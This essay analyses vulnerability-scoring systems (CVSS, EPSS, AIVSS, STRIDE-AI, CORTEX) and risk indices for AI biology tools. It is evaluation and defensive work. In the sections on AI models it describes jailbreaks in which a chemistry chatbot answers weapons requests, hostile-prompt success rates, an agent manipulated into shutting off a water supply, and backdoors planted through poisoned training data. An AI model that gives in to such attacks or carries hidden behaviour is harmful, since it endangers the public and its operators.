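Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run hostile code in the browser of someone who visits a trusted website. The reflected kind requires the victim to click a special link, while the stored kind sits on the page and affects everyone who opens it. Raters disagreed about whether opening a page counts as user interaction. It does in the official examples, but about 30% of the participants had never read any CVSS documentation.

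Of the three metrics, Scope produced the most disagreement. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Raters split close to 60–40 on every flaw, whatever its type, so the answer seemed to depend more on the rater than on the flaw.

The fairly high agreement of 0.75 for intercepted traffic somewhat overstates how close the raters' scores would be. Finn's coefficient treats the options as equally spaced, so choosing "adjacent" instead of "network" counts as one step and choosing "local" counts as two. In the CVSS equation, however, choosing "adjacent" lowers the number from 0.85 to 0.62, and choosing "local" lowers it only slightly further, to 0.55. Other things being equal, raters who disagreed about the intercepted traffic would therefore end up with scores almost as far apart as those who disagreed about Chrome.

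The version 3 equation shows how such disagreements affect a score. Suppose a cross-site scripting flaw is easy to exploit over the network without an account, and causes a low loss of confidentiality and integrity but no loss of availability.

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| **User interaction required** | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| **No user interaction** | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The four scores span 1.8 points, about fourteen times the average distance that Mell and colleagues found between the equation and the experts. A company that fixes every flaw rated 7 or above would fix this flaw under only one of the four scores. If the two disputed answers were independent and raters split on them as they did for stored cross-site scripting, about one rater in six would give that score.

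Some raters also decide on a score first and then pick ratings that produce it. One participant admitted choosing a physical attack vector arbitrarily because it produced the low score that seemed right. A score made this way matches the rater's opinion, but other people can't use the ratings behind it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants each re-scored two of the flaws they had rated before. Wunder and colleagues reported that 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 severity levels, 51 (43%) changed. The researchers had picked some of the least consistently rated flaws, so the usual rate may be lower. Still, because many raters changed their own ratings, differences in their settled views can't explain all of the earlier disagreement.

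Years of experience with CVSS had no detectable effect on how often participants gave the officially correct answers, but consulting the documentation while scoring improved their results. In a company, colleagues may also catch some errors, as 55% of the participants said that co-workers always or often review their scores.

### Version 4

FIRST released version 4 in November 2023. The new version replaced scope with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. It also divided "user interaction required" into passive interaction, such as visiting a page, and active interaction, such as deliberately overriding a warning.

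The new version also dropped the old equation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that there are about 15 million possible combinations of ratings, including optional ratings, which is too many for volunteers to compare. The interest group therefore sorted them into 270 sets.

CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, by a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the six groupings behind the 270 sets. Each grouping condenses several ratings, or in one case a single rating, into two or three levels:

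| Grouping | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attacker's position, privileges and need for user interaction | 3 |
| Complexity of the attack and conditions it requires | 2 |
| Damage to the flawed system | 3 |
| Damage to other systems | 3 |
| Known attacks or attack code | 3 |
| Whether the worst damage affects something the organisation especially needs | 2 |

Multiplying the levels gives 324 combinations, but 54 of them are impossible because a flaw that does no serious damage to the flawed system can't seriously damage the part the organisation needs most. That leaves 270.

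Experts then compared combinations that represented the sets, and the group ranked the sets with Elo, the chess rating method. A set wins a match when an expert judges it more severe than another, and it earns more points for beating a highly ranked set. The point gap between two sets predicts how often an expert will judge the higher-ranked one more severe. With the usual chess settings, a 100-point lead predicts that this will happen about 64% of the time.

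The group wanted to keep the old severity levels, so it asked its members, of whom there were more than 30, where the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical should fall in the new ranking. Five replied, and the group averaged their answers. Each level has a limited number of available scores, such as the eleven from 9.0 to 10.0, so the group gave neighbouring sets within a level the same score until the number of different scores matched that limit. It then made small adjustments so that any change to a rating changes the score by at least 0.1.

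Version 4 is a clear improvement on version 3 because its ordering comes directly from comparisons, without numerical weights such as 0.62 that need justification. The gap between two Elo ratings also has a definite meaning, although it predicts an expert's opinion. The boundaries between severity levels have a weaker basis. Many companies decide what to fix by whether a score reaches 7.0, and that threshold now depends on the views of five volunteers. CERT/CC went further and dropped the number entirely. It reproduced the severity levels with lookup tables and argued that organisations can set priorities without a numerical score, which people often misread.

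FIRST warned against using the basic score alone to assess risk, because it measures severity. To estimate risk better, users have to add information about current attacks and their own systems, which published scores usually leave out. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants used CVSS to decide what to fix first, and only 55% used either of version 3's optional scores.

### A score tested on what attackers did

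The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also hosts, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, its machine-learning model uses about 1,400 inputs, such as whether attack code is public. Its developers train it on observed attacks and update its estimates every day. Anyone with the attack records can check the estimates against them a month later.

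Empirical Security, which helps build the EPSS model and sells support for it, compared EPSS with CVSS on about 239,000 flaws in *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025). One strategy was to fix every flaw that CVSS rates 7 or above. The other was to fix every flaw above an EPSS threshold that caught roughly the same share of the flaws attackers exploited in the following 30 days.

| | CVSS of 7 or above | EPSS version 4 |
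|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws to fix | 50.7% | 6% |
| Share of exploited flaws caught | 74.6% | About the same |
| Share of fixes that dealt with an exploited flaw | 6% | 47% |

The CVSS strategy means fixing about 121,000 flaws, and the EPSS strategy about 14,000. Picking half of the flaws at random would have caught half of the exploited ones, so the CVSS strategy did about one and a half times as well as chance, and EPSS about twelve times as well. CVSS did even worse in an earlier comparison. Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, found that 5% to 7% of the flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more were exploited, compared with 5.5% of all flaws.

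The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, because its base score was never meant to predict attacks. EPSS does not measure how much damage an attack would do, so a company that wants to estimate its risk needs both. Still, the difference is large enough to show that a score can match expert judgement to within 0.13 points and yet predict attacks poorly.

The current EPSS model, version 5, was released in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.025, in line with the roughly one flaw in 40 that is ever exploited. The measure doesn't test calibration. The company said it had improved calibration too, but gave no figure.

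Fixing flaws in a good order has become more important because there are many more of them to fix. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws published by notable organisations in June 2026. That was more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws on its own.

### Why catastrophes leave no such record

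The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) works because its developers have so much data on real attacks. They see attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month, so when version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years, they could measure the decline and train a replacement.

Almost any estimate of a catastrophe's probability is compatible with the historical record. If an engineered pandemic had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in 51 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one, during which nothing relevant changed. Looking at many systems at once helps, but can still leave too little data. If each of 1,000 AI tools had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of enabling a disaster, the expected wait for the first would be a century, and one disaster would be far too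 little to test a ranking of 1,000 tools.

Failed attacks are also easier to detect in software than in biology. Decoy computers and intrusion detectors record attacks on a flaw even when every real target has already fixed it, so defenders can act on a high EPSS score and still collect evidence of whether it was right. But if a developer withdraws a biological AI tool because of a high score and no harm follows, nobody can tell whether the score was wrong or the withdrawal worked.

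Even in software, there is the least data on the attacks that most resemble a planned catastrophe. 蔡小靚 (2026), in *Day 9｜EPSS*, looked up a flaw in Juniper network equipment that is on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. EPSS put its chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at only 1.7%. This score doesn't contradict the listing, since past attacks don't guarantee new ones. But attackers had used the flaw in a few targeted operations, and the sensors that supply data to EPSS mostly detect large-scale attacks.

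Evaluators could try to work around the shortage by training a model on minor misuse of AI, which is common enough to count. The model would learn mainly from people such as fraudsters, who want quick results from cheap, convenient tools. A group planning mass murder might spend years on the attempt and choose a tool that fraudsters don't use.

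## Scoring attacks on AI models with software-security scales

CVSS measures the damage from a flaw as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and many attacks on AI models cause none of these. Suppose a university's chatbot for chemistry students is meant to refuse requests for help with weapons but answers one in full. The chatbot has leaked no private data and altered no records, and it is still running. Under version 3 of CVSS, a flaw that causes none of the three losses scores 0.

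An analyst could argue that the chatbot lost its integrity when it broke its own rules. If any student with an account can easily get the answer, CVSS scores the attack 4.3 for a low loss of integrity and 6.5 for a high one. Neither score depends on what someone could do with the answer, even though that is why the chatbot should have refused.

Attacks on a chatbot are also hard to score because their success can depend on chance. The chatbot might refuse the same request nineteen times and answer it the twentieth. CVSS version 3 rates attack complexity only as low or high, so it can't record a success rate. As with the theft of model weights, a low success rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying.

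Fixes are also less definitive than in ordinary software. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, who designed the STRIDE-AI risk matrix, tried 50 hostile prompts three times each on a test chatbot. After they strengthened its defences, the prompts' success rate fell from 80% to 15%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times still has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

### A test without an expert panel

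Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, ran an early test of whether existing scales suit attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types. The types differ mainly in what the attacker wants, such as getting past a model's refusals, copying the model or finding out what data it was trained on.

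Each attack was scored with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating rates likelihood and impact using a longer list of factors. SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, sorts flaws by how urgently a defender should respond.

Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) supplied the ratings. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three ratings for each factor, rounded the result and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves. They then measured how much the ratings varied across attacks. For DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, which use categories, they used entropy, which is 0 if every attack gets the same rating and rises as the ratings become more evenly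 divided. If seven of eight attacks get "network" and one gets "local", the entropy is 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

The scores varied little from attack to attack. General factors distinguished the attacks better than specific factors with fixed options, such as those in CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing scales are of limited use for attacks on language models and called for more flexible scales.

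Low spread in the ratings is weak evidence for that conclusion. Anyone can send a message to a public chatbot over the internet, so "network" is the right rating for most attacks on one. That rating is accurate, even though it doesn't help anyone decide which attack to deal with first. A large spread wouldn't show that a scale is useful either, because ratings assigned at random would also vary widely.

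The coefficient of variation depends on the mean as well as the spread. It is 41% for scores of 1, 2 and 3 but 10% for scores of 7, 8 and 9, so a factor on which most attacks score high will seem to have little spread. Entropy depends on the number of options, and its maximum is 1 bit for a rating with two options and 2 bits for one with four. Averaging can also hide differences between attacks. If the three models rate one attack 9, 5 and 1 and another 1, 5 and 9, both attacks average 5, although two of the models rated them very differently.

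An expert panel could have shown whether the scales were at fault. If experts ranked the attacks in a clear order of seriousness and CVSS gave them all nearly the same score, CVSS would be missing real differences between them. If the experts also found the attacks about equally serious, the similar scores would be accurate. Without a panel, nobody can rule out a third explanation, that the language models gave poor ratings.

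Mansour Bahar and Wazan avoided a panel because they thought manual scoring could take months or years and human raters might be biased. The time estimate looks too high. Mell and colleagues' twelve experts compared 66 kinds of software flaw in 3.5 hours on average. Reading up on 56 attacks would take longer, but a small panel could probably have ranked a sample in a few days.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the language models against existing ratings for nine software flaws with catalogue numbers from 2014 to 2019. The models matched 66 of the 68 CVSS ratings but only 27 of the 36 SSVC ratings. One of the two CVSS errors was enough to raise a flaw's score from 7.2 to 9.8. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. Such changes account for two of the nine SSVC differences. The other seven concern a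 flaw's usefulness to attackers, its technical impact or its effect on public safety, which change less over time.

The models may also have closely matched the official CVSS ratings of these flaws partly because they learned those ratings in training. The ratings had been on public websites for years, whereas the 56 attacks had no official ratings.

### Four replacements

Several groups have since designed scales specifically for AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guides to software security, is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and act using software tools. Huang (2026) announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

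Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, proposed a general score for AI system failures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a program that searches a language model for failures and had experts score what it found. STRIDE-AI is the fourth.

| Scheme | Formula | Where the weights come from | Agreement between raters |
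|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS 0.8 | CVSS score plus an uplift for the agent's abilities, reduced for mitigations | Designers' choice; ten factors count equally | No figure |
| CORTEX | Transformed likelihood × impact, five modifiers and a simulation | Adjustable | Not among the paper's stated contributions |
| STRIDE-AI | Likelihood × impact | No weights; designers chose the cut-offs | Untested, as its designers acknowledge |
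| Red-teaming rubric | Weighted sum of four ratings | Designers' choice | Measured, but no figure |

### How AIVSS adds to a CVSS score

An analyst starts with the flaw's score under version 4 of CVSS and then calculates:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors describe the agent more than the flaw. They cover its autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, links with other agents and ability to modify itself. Each factor is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it works, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

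In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gets an online assistant to give inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the ten factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. The final score is 7.1, which counts as high. If the analyst had scored any one factor half a point lower, the final score would have been 6.7, or medium.

OWASP raises a flaw's CVSS score to account for the agent's abilities. The increase fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it is largest for the mildest flaws. OWASP calls these abilities a "force multiplier", but a real multiplier would add most to the worst flaws. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0, in an agent whose factors add up to 7.5, would score 7.3 and count as high, even though it does no damage that CVSS measures.

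The formula also narrows the range of scores. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, covering all four severity levels from low to critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and all are high or critical. The coefficient of variation falls from 31% to 9%, so AIVSS is more open than CVSS to the criticism that its scores vary too little. Only one of the 45 possible pairs of examples changes order, although OWASP warns that the uplift can significantly change the ranking.

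OWASP's scoring method counts some facts twice. It tells analysts to consider every system an AI agent can reach when they rate the damage for CVSS, then to add points for the agent's tools and its links with other agents, which are often how it reaches those systems.

The mitigation factor has a larger effect. It cuts the score of any flaw with strong mitigations by about a third, however much damage the flaw could do. The highest possible score is then 6.7 (10 × 0.67), so such a flaw can never rank above medium. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

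OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or treat 9.4 and 9.7 as different, because the scores are ordinal. This is good advice, but the formula itself adds up ten ordinal ratings, which has the same problem as averaging them.

In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to its framework how severe they considered the framework's ten risks. They ranked access-control failures first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, however, goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten. If risks in the same survey tier are treated as tied, the rank correlation between the survey and the worked scores is about zero. This comparison is rough, because each worked score covers a single scenario and the goal-manipulation scenario is mild. OWASP called the survey "an external validation signal", but the respondents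 weren't external to the framework, and it is hard to see what their answers validate.

The average ratings in the survey differed by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP took this narrow spread as a sign that the risks are closely connected, and as support for scoring them with many factors. Mansour Bahar and Wazan, by contrast, read a narrow spread as a fault in the scale. OWASP's spread could also mean that the contributors disagreed, since people who answer at random produce averages that are all about the same. A measure of agreement between the contributors would have helped to settle what it meant.

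### The evidence behind the other three

CORTEX draws on the most data, more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents that Muhammad and colleagues sorted into 29 groups of vulnerability. Each vulnerability's score starts as likelihood times impact, which an exponential function transforms to reflect risk aversion. Modifiers then account for context, governance, technical exposure, place of deployment and remaining risk. The last step includes a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the score many times with randomly varied inputs to show how much it changes.

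The categories come from the incidents, but the incidents are a poor basis for estimating likelihoods because the databases leave out undetected cases and contain no examples of the largest disasters. The simulation can show how much a score depends on uncertain inputs, but not whether those inputs are right.

The exponential function may not rank a rare catastrophe above a common accident either. In the earlier risk-matrix example, the catastrophe scored 1 × 5 = 5 and the accident 5 × 2 = 10. Any increasing function applied to these products keeps the accident ahead. The exponential could reverse the order only if it applied to impact before the multiplication. For instance, if each step of impact doubled the value, the catastrophe would score 1 × 32 = 32 and the accident 5 × 4 = 20.

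STRIDE-AI's only case study is the chatbot whose defences Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz strengthened. They scored its risk as 4 × 5 = 20 before the change and 2 × 5 = 10 after it. The likelihood scale is based on the skill and resources an attack requires and whether tools for it are public. It doesn't specify that a fall in the attack success rate from 80% to 15% should lower the score by two points. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's initial score of 20 counts as "critical", because the threshold is 20 in the text but more than 20 in a caption.

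Two reviewers independently judged whether each attack on the chatbot had succeeded and settled disagreements by consensus. Their agreement would show how reliably people can recognise a successful attack, but not how reliably they can rate risk. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz plan to test the risk ratings in a study with several assessors.

The red-teaming rubric takes the most direct approach to chance, because one of its four ratings is how consistently a failure recurs. Experts rate each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth (how easily similar prompts trigger it), novelty and reproducibility. The total is:

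Score = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × breadth + 0.2 × novelty + 0.2 × reproducibility

Wei and colleagues call a failure high-severity if its total is at least 7, and 21 of the 47 failures they found qualified. The label is misleading because a failure with a 3 for severity and a 10 for everything else gets 7.2 and qualifies, while one with a 10 for severity and a 4 for everything else gets 6.4 and doesn't.

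Novelty is an odd part of a measure of danger, though it makes sense for researchers who want to reward new discoveries. A failure can lose up to 1.8 points as it becomes well known, even though more people can then exploit it. By contrast, the threat multiplier in AIVSS rises when someone demonstrates a flaw and again when attackers start to use it.

Wei and colleagues fitted the weights in the software that detects failures to human-labelled examples. They could have fitted the rubric's weights similarly, by asking experts to rank some failures overall and finding the weights that best reproduced that ranking.

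### One flaw, two severity levels

Suppose the chemistry chatbot fully answers a request for help with a weapon about one time in twenty. It has no tools and can't act on its own. Students need an account but no special skill, and the university has no other safeguards.

Under AIVSS, the chatbot scores 1 for unpredictability, 0.5 each for language, opacity and memory, and 0 for the other six factors, which adds up to 2.5.

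| | AIVSS | STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 0, because nobody loses confidentiality, integrity or availability | 5, for a full bypass of the safety rules |
| Other ratings | 2.5 out of 10 for the agent's abilities | 4 for likelihood, because the attack takes little skill |
| Calculation | 0 + 10 × 0.25 × 0.97 | 4 × 5 |
| Result | 2.4, low | 20, critical |

The schemes differ in how they rate damage. STRIDE-AI lists a full safety bypass as an example of the worst impact, whereas AIVSS uses the CVSS definition of damage. An analyst who counts the forbidden answer as a low loss of integrity would start from a CVSS score of 5.3 and end with an AIVSS score of 6.4, or medium. The result then depends mostly on how the analyst interprets "integrity".

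STRIDE-AI can also rate an attack lower than AIVSS does. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker with privileged access causes an agent to shut down a city's water supply, which AIVSS scores at 9.2, or critical. An analyst using STRIDE-AI might choose 2 for likelihood, because few people have that access, and 5 for impact, which multiply to 10, or medium. A security team would deal with the water supply first under AIVSS and the chatbot first under STRIDE-AI.

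### Whose flaw is it?

A CVSS score usually accompanies an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that these identifiers should generally go to the software around a model. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability.

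NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates one of those properties, and whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack. It compares a model to a database that answers every query it receives. If an application passes on queries it should have blocked, the flaw is in the application. NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, a model that someone has deliberately given hidden behaviour by tampering with its training data, because users can identify and replace that particular file.

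This is convincing when a company runs the application and an outsider attacks it, because the company can limit access, watch for suspicious requests and filter the answers. It is much less convincing for misuse of a model that anyone can download, because the person who wants to cause harm also controls the application and has no reason to fix it. Model developers can also train one version to refuse a request that an earlier version answered, so some failures are specific to a model.

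Dual-use capabilities are even harder to score. A biology model that designs proteins well is working as its makers intended, even when a design would help someone make a weapon. There may be no flaw to catalogue, but someone still has to decide what to do about the capability.

### Sorting capabilities by what to do about them

SSVC is designed for this kind of decision. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses it to decide which software flaws need attention. The version that Mansour Bahar and Wazan used has four criteria: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how useful it is to them, how much technical damage it allows and whether it threatens public safety. Each has two or three possible answers, which makes 36 combinations, few enough for experts to discuss every one. CISA assigns each flaw one of four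 responses, from "Track" for the least urgent to "Act" for the most urgent, without arithmetic.

OWASP is preparing an SSVC companion to AIVSS, and policy researchers have suggested a version of SSVC for dual-use capabilities. Under their plan, AI developers and outside researchers would report worrying capabilities to a US government office, which would alert the agencies best able to respond. Government, industry and academics would first agree on which attributes matter, such as possible public impact and ease of exploitation, and on what action each combination requires.

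For the chemistry chatbot, the agencies would have to state how quickly someone should respond to a system that sometimes helps with weapons, rather than leave that to the definition of integrity. They might still disagree about the categories, because "high" could mean ten expected deaths to one person and more than a thousand to another. The researchers therefore wanted agreement on the order of magnitude behind each label, which again requires estimating probabilities and deaths.

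A top category of "more than 1,000 expected deaths" would also compress the range as a risk matrix does, giving very different risks the same rating. That does little harm if every report in the category needs the most urgent response and there are enough people to respond. If one team has to choose between two of these reports, it will need the estimate of expected deaths for each.

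## RAND's risk scores for AI tools in biology

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, gives biology models colour ratings based on how much they could contribute to misuse and how easily people can get them. These models may have no flaw that CVSS could score. Other reports already cite the index's results, but the two organisations have not named the tools they rated, so outsiders can't check whether they would give them the same colours.

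### From 1,131 tools to 57

The team first defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. According to Zakaria, literature searches then found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45. These add up to 1,131, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the index's total as 1,107. The difference matters little because the team rated only a small part of either total.

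It shortlisted 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities, roughly meaning they might be among the most advanced of their kind. It then chose 57 of them that covered a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

This is a sensible way to get an overview of a field, but it limits the conclusions anyone can draw. The team rated 13 of the 57 tools red, or 23%. The 57 were not a random sample, so that percentage may not hold for the whole shortlist or for all AI tools in biology. The other 310 shortlisted tools have no colour rating. If just one in twenty of them deserved a red rating, that would add about 15 red tools, more than the 13 already identified.

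The shortlist may also have missed tools that would appeal to an attacker. A tool's maturity counts towards its rating, but a search for frontier capabilities favours new tools. A small group might find an older program with good instructions more useful than a new one that is hard to run outside the laboratory that built it.

### How two ratings become a colour

The team rated each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capability and on its maturity and availability, meaning how ready it is for use and who can get it. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that the capability ratings run from "very low" to "critical" and depend partly on which properties of a pathogen the tool could help to alter. The combined ratings put 13 tools in red ("recommended action") and 15 in amber ("consider action"). The other 29 needed no immediate action.

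Any method of this kind needs a rule for scoring a dangerous tool that almost nobody can use. The table shows three imaginary tools, rated from 1 to 5 on an invented scale.

| Imaginary tool | Capability | Availability | Sum | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, open only to vetted researchers | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Moderate, free to download | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
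| Harmless, free to download | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The powerful tool and the harmless one get the same result under any rule that treats the two ratings alike, such as taking their sum, their product, the higher rating or the lower one. A good rule has to treat the ratings differently, because a harmless tool stays harmless however many people download it, while a powerful one can become available to everyone in a day if somebody leaks it or its developer releases it. As Zakaria warned, nobody can recall a tool after an open release. A lookup table could account for this by rating every tool with a critical capability at least amber.

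*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports no correlation in the index between the tools' misuse-relevant capabilities and their accessibility. This is worrying because it suggests that developers do not hold back their most dangerous tools. It is also mildly good news for the scoring method, since the two ratings seem to provide separate information. But in a sample of 57, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 would not be statistically significant. The team also picked tools with potential frontier capabilities, which probably narrowed the range of capability ratings and made any real correlation harder to detect.

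The index is often cited for its finding about open-source tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that eight of the 13 tools with high misuse potential (61.5%) were fully open source. If availability raises a tool's rating, that alone would make open tools more common among those rated red. It is also unclear whether the red tools were more open than the rest, because the figure for all 57 tools, 82.5%, includes any tool with at least one open-source component.

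Writers who cite the index also describe red in stronger terms than Zakaria did. Zakaria labelled it "recommended action", and the index was meant to help pick out tools for deeper assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same 23% as having "high misuse potential", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls them "potentially dangerous". Calling a tool dangerous requires more evidence than recommending a closer look, because the recommendation can be right even if the tool turns out to be safe.

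### Ratings instead of tests

CLTR had already argued for rating these tools before trying to test them. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues wrote that biological tools differ from one another far more than chatbots do. Their inputs, outputs and the skills needed to run them all vary, so a test for a protein-design tool would be no use for a tool that assembles genomes.

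It is also hard to know in advance which tools to test. The computing power used to train a model helps identify the leading chatbots, but some leading biological tools need fairly little of it. Their developers are scattered across universities and companies, so a government can't watch only a few large firms. Tests can also create risks, because having a tool complete one step towards a weapon may show other people how to do it.

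Smith and colleagues therefore recommended rating many tools based on the scientific literature and consultations with experts. If the ratings suggest that a group of tools is risky, specialists can probe those tools directly and use what they find to help design automated tests for later models.

When discussing tests, Smith and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which steps in developing a biological weapon are the greatest obstacles, and therefore which tools would help an attacker most. Anyone rating a tool's misuse-relevant capability has to make the same judgement with the same lack of knowledge. Smith and colleagues expected that rating many tools would improve that knowledge. This seems a fair reason to use the ratings to decide what to examine next, but a weaker reason to use them to decide what to restrict.

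Ratings based on publications also depend on what the developers chose to write. If two teams build equally capable tools and only one describes a worrying use, a rater who relies on their papers may give that team's tool the higher score. This could lead developers who want to avoid a red rating to disclose less in their papers.

### Scoring a modification instead of a tool

*Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, which RAND published in February 2026, describes another scoring method. The method scores changes that someone might make to a virus with the help of AI, and it covers five properties of viruses, such as how they spread.

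The score combines the impact a modification would have with a measure of the skill an actor needs and how far AI raises that actor's skill. A modification can therefore become riskier even though its biological effect stays the same, for example if a better AI model lets less skilled people attempt it.

Analysts who rate how far AI raises skill must choose between measuring the relative and the absolute increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and an expert group's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance increases tenfold and the group's by only half, but the group gains ten percentage points and the novice less than one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about states, which may gain less in relative terms but use a modest gain to greater effect. It recommends reporting the gain separately for each type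 of user.

The gain also depends on the task. The same review describes a randomised study in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete them. In another study, which used only computer-based tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with just the internet. These studies tested general language models rather than specialised biology tools, but they show why a single figure for how much AI helps could be badly wrong for a particular step.

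Skill ratings also go out of date quickly, because AI agents can make a biology tool easier to misuse even when the tool itself has not changed. Smith and colleagues had listed the technical skill that biological tools require as one of the obstacles to testing them. By June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues had tested seven AI agents and found that they could manage initial interactions with such tools (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026). They concluded that agents could lower the expertise barrier, and called for targeted tests of the agents' ability to design things with the tools.

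RAND's researchers acknowledged that the thresholds in their scoring method still need either an empirical basis or a consensus among experts. Experiments could show, for example, that people above a certain score succeed much more often at a harmless substitute task. Agreement among experts would show only that the threshold matches their opinions, as with the severity levels in version 4 of CVSS. A consensus may be enough for deciding which projects a committee should read first, but it would be weak grounds for banning one.

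### How mature is the technology?

In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) rated whole technologies rather than individual tools. They used expert elicitation to judge the current and near-future maturity of eight life-science technologies. They then assessed how each could lower the barriers that keep terrorist groups and other nonstate actors from creating biological agents.

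They had to place each technology in the chain of steps because progress on an easy step may matter very little. Suppose a project has two steps, with chances of success of 50% and 1%, so its overall chance of success is 0.5%. A new technology that raises the chance for the easier step to 90% raises the overall chance to only 0.9%, while one that raises the chance for the harder step to 10% raises it to 5%. An analyst who looked only at maturity might give both technologies the same score.

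Maturity is easier to check than most quantities in this field because nobody has to wait for an attack. If experts expect a technology to be in routine use within three years, someone can look at products, prices and publications three years later to see whether they were right. A good record on maturity would not show that the same experts can tell how much a technology would help a terrorist, but it would be a reason to take that part of their ratings more seriously.

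Del Castello and Willis presented their work as a demonstration of a method and called for a wider range of experts. A technology's developers may consider it ready when it works in their own laboratory, while its buyers may not consider it ready until it works without an expert present, so a panel drawn mostly from one group could shift every rating in the same direction.

### Which checks are missing?

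A basic check on the Global Risk Index would be to have two teams rate the same tools separately, but Zakaria's presentation gives no figure for agreement between raters. It also reports no comparison between the index's colours and direct tests of the tools, although Zakaria urged assessing the priority tools more deeply through evaluations and red-teaming.

Testing only the priority tools would reveal false alarms but no misses. If tests confirmed ten of the 13 red ratings, the team would know that the other three were too high, but not whether any of the 29 tools that needed no immediate action were dangerous. Testers could pick ten of those 29 at random, but even if they found nothing, as many as six of the remaining 19 could be dangerous at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing these tools would also take time and carry some security risk, even though most are probably harmless, so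 testers would understandably be reluctant to start with them.

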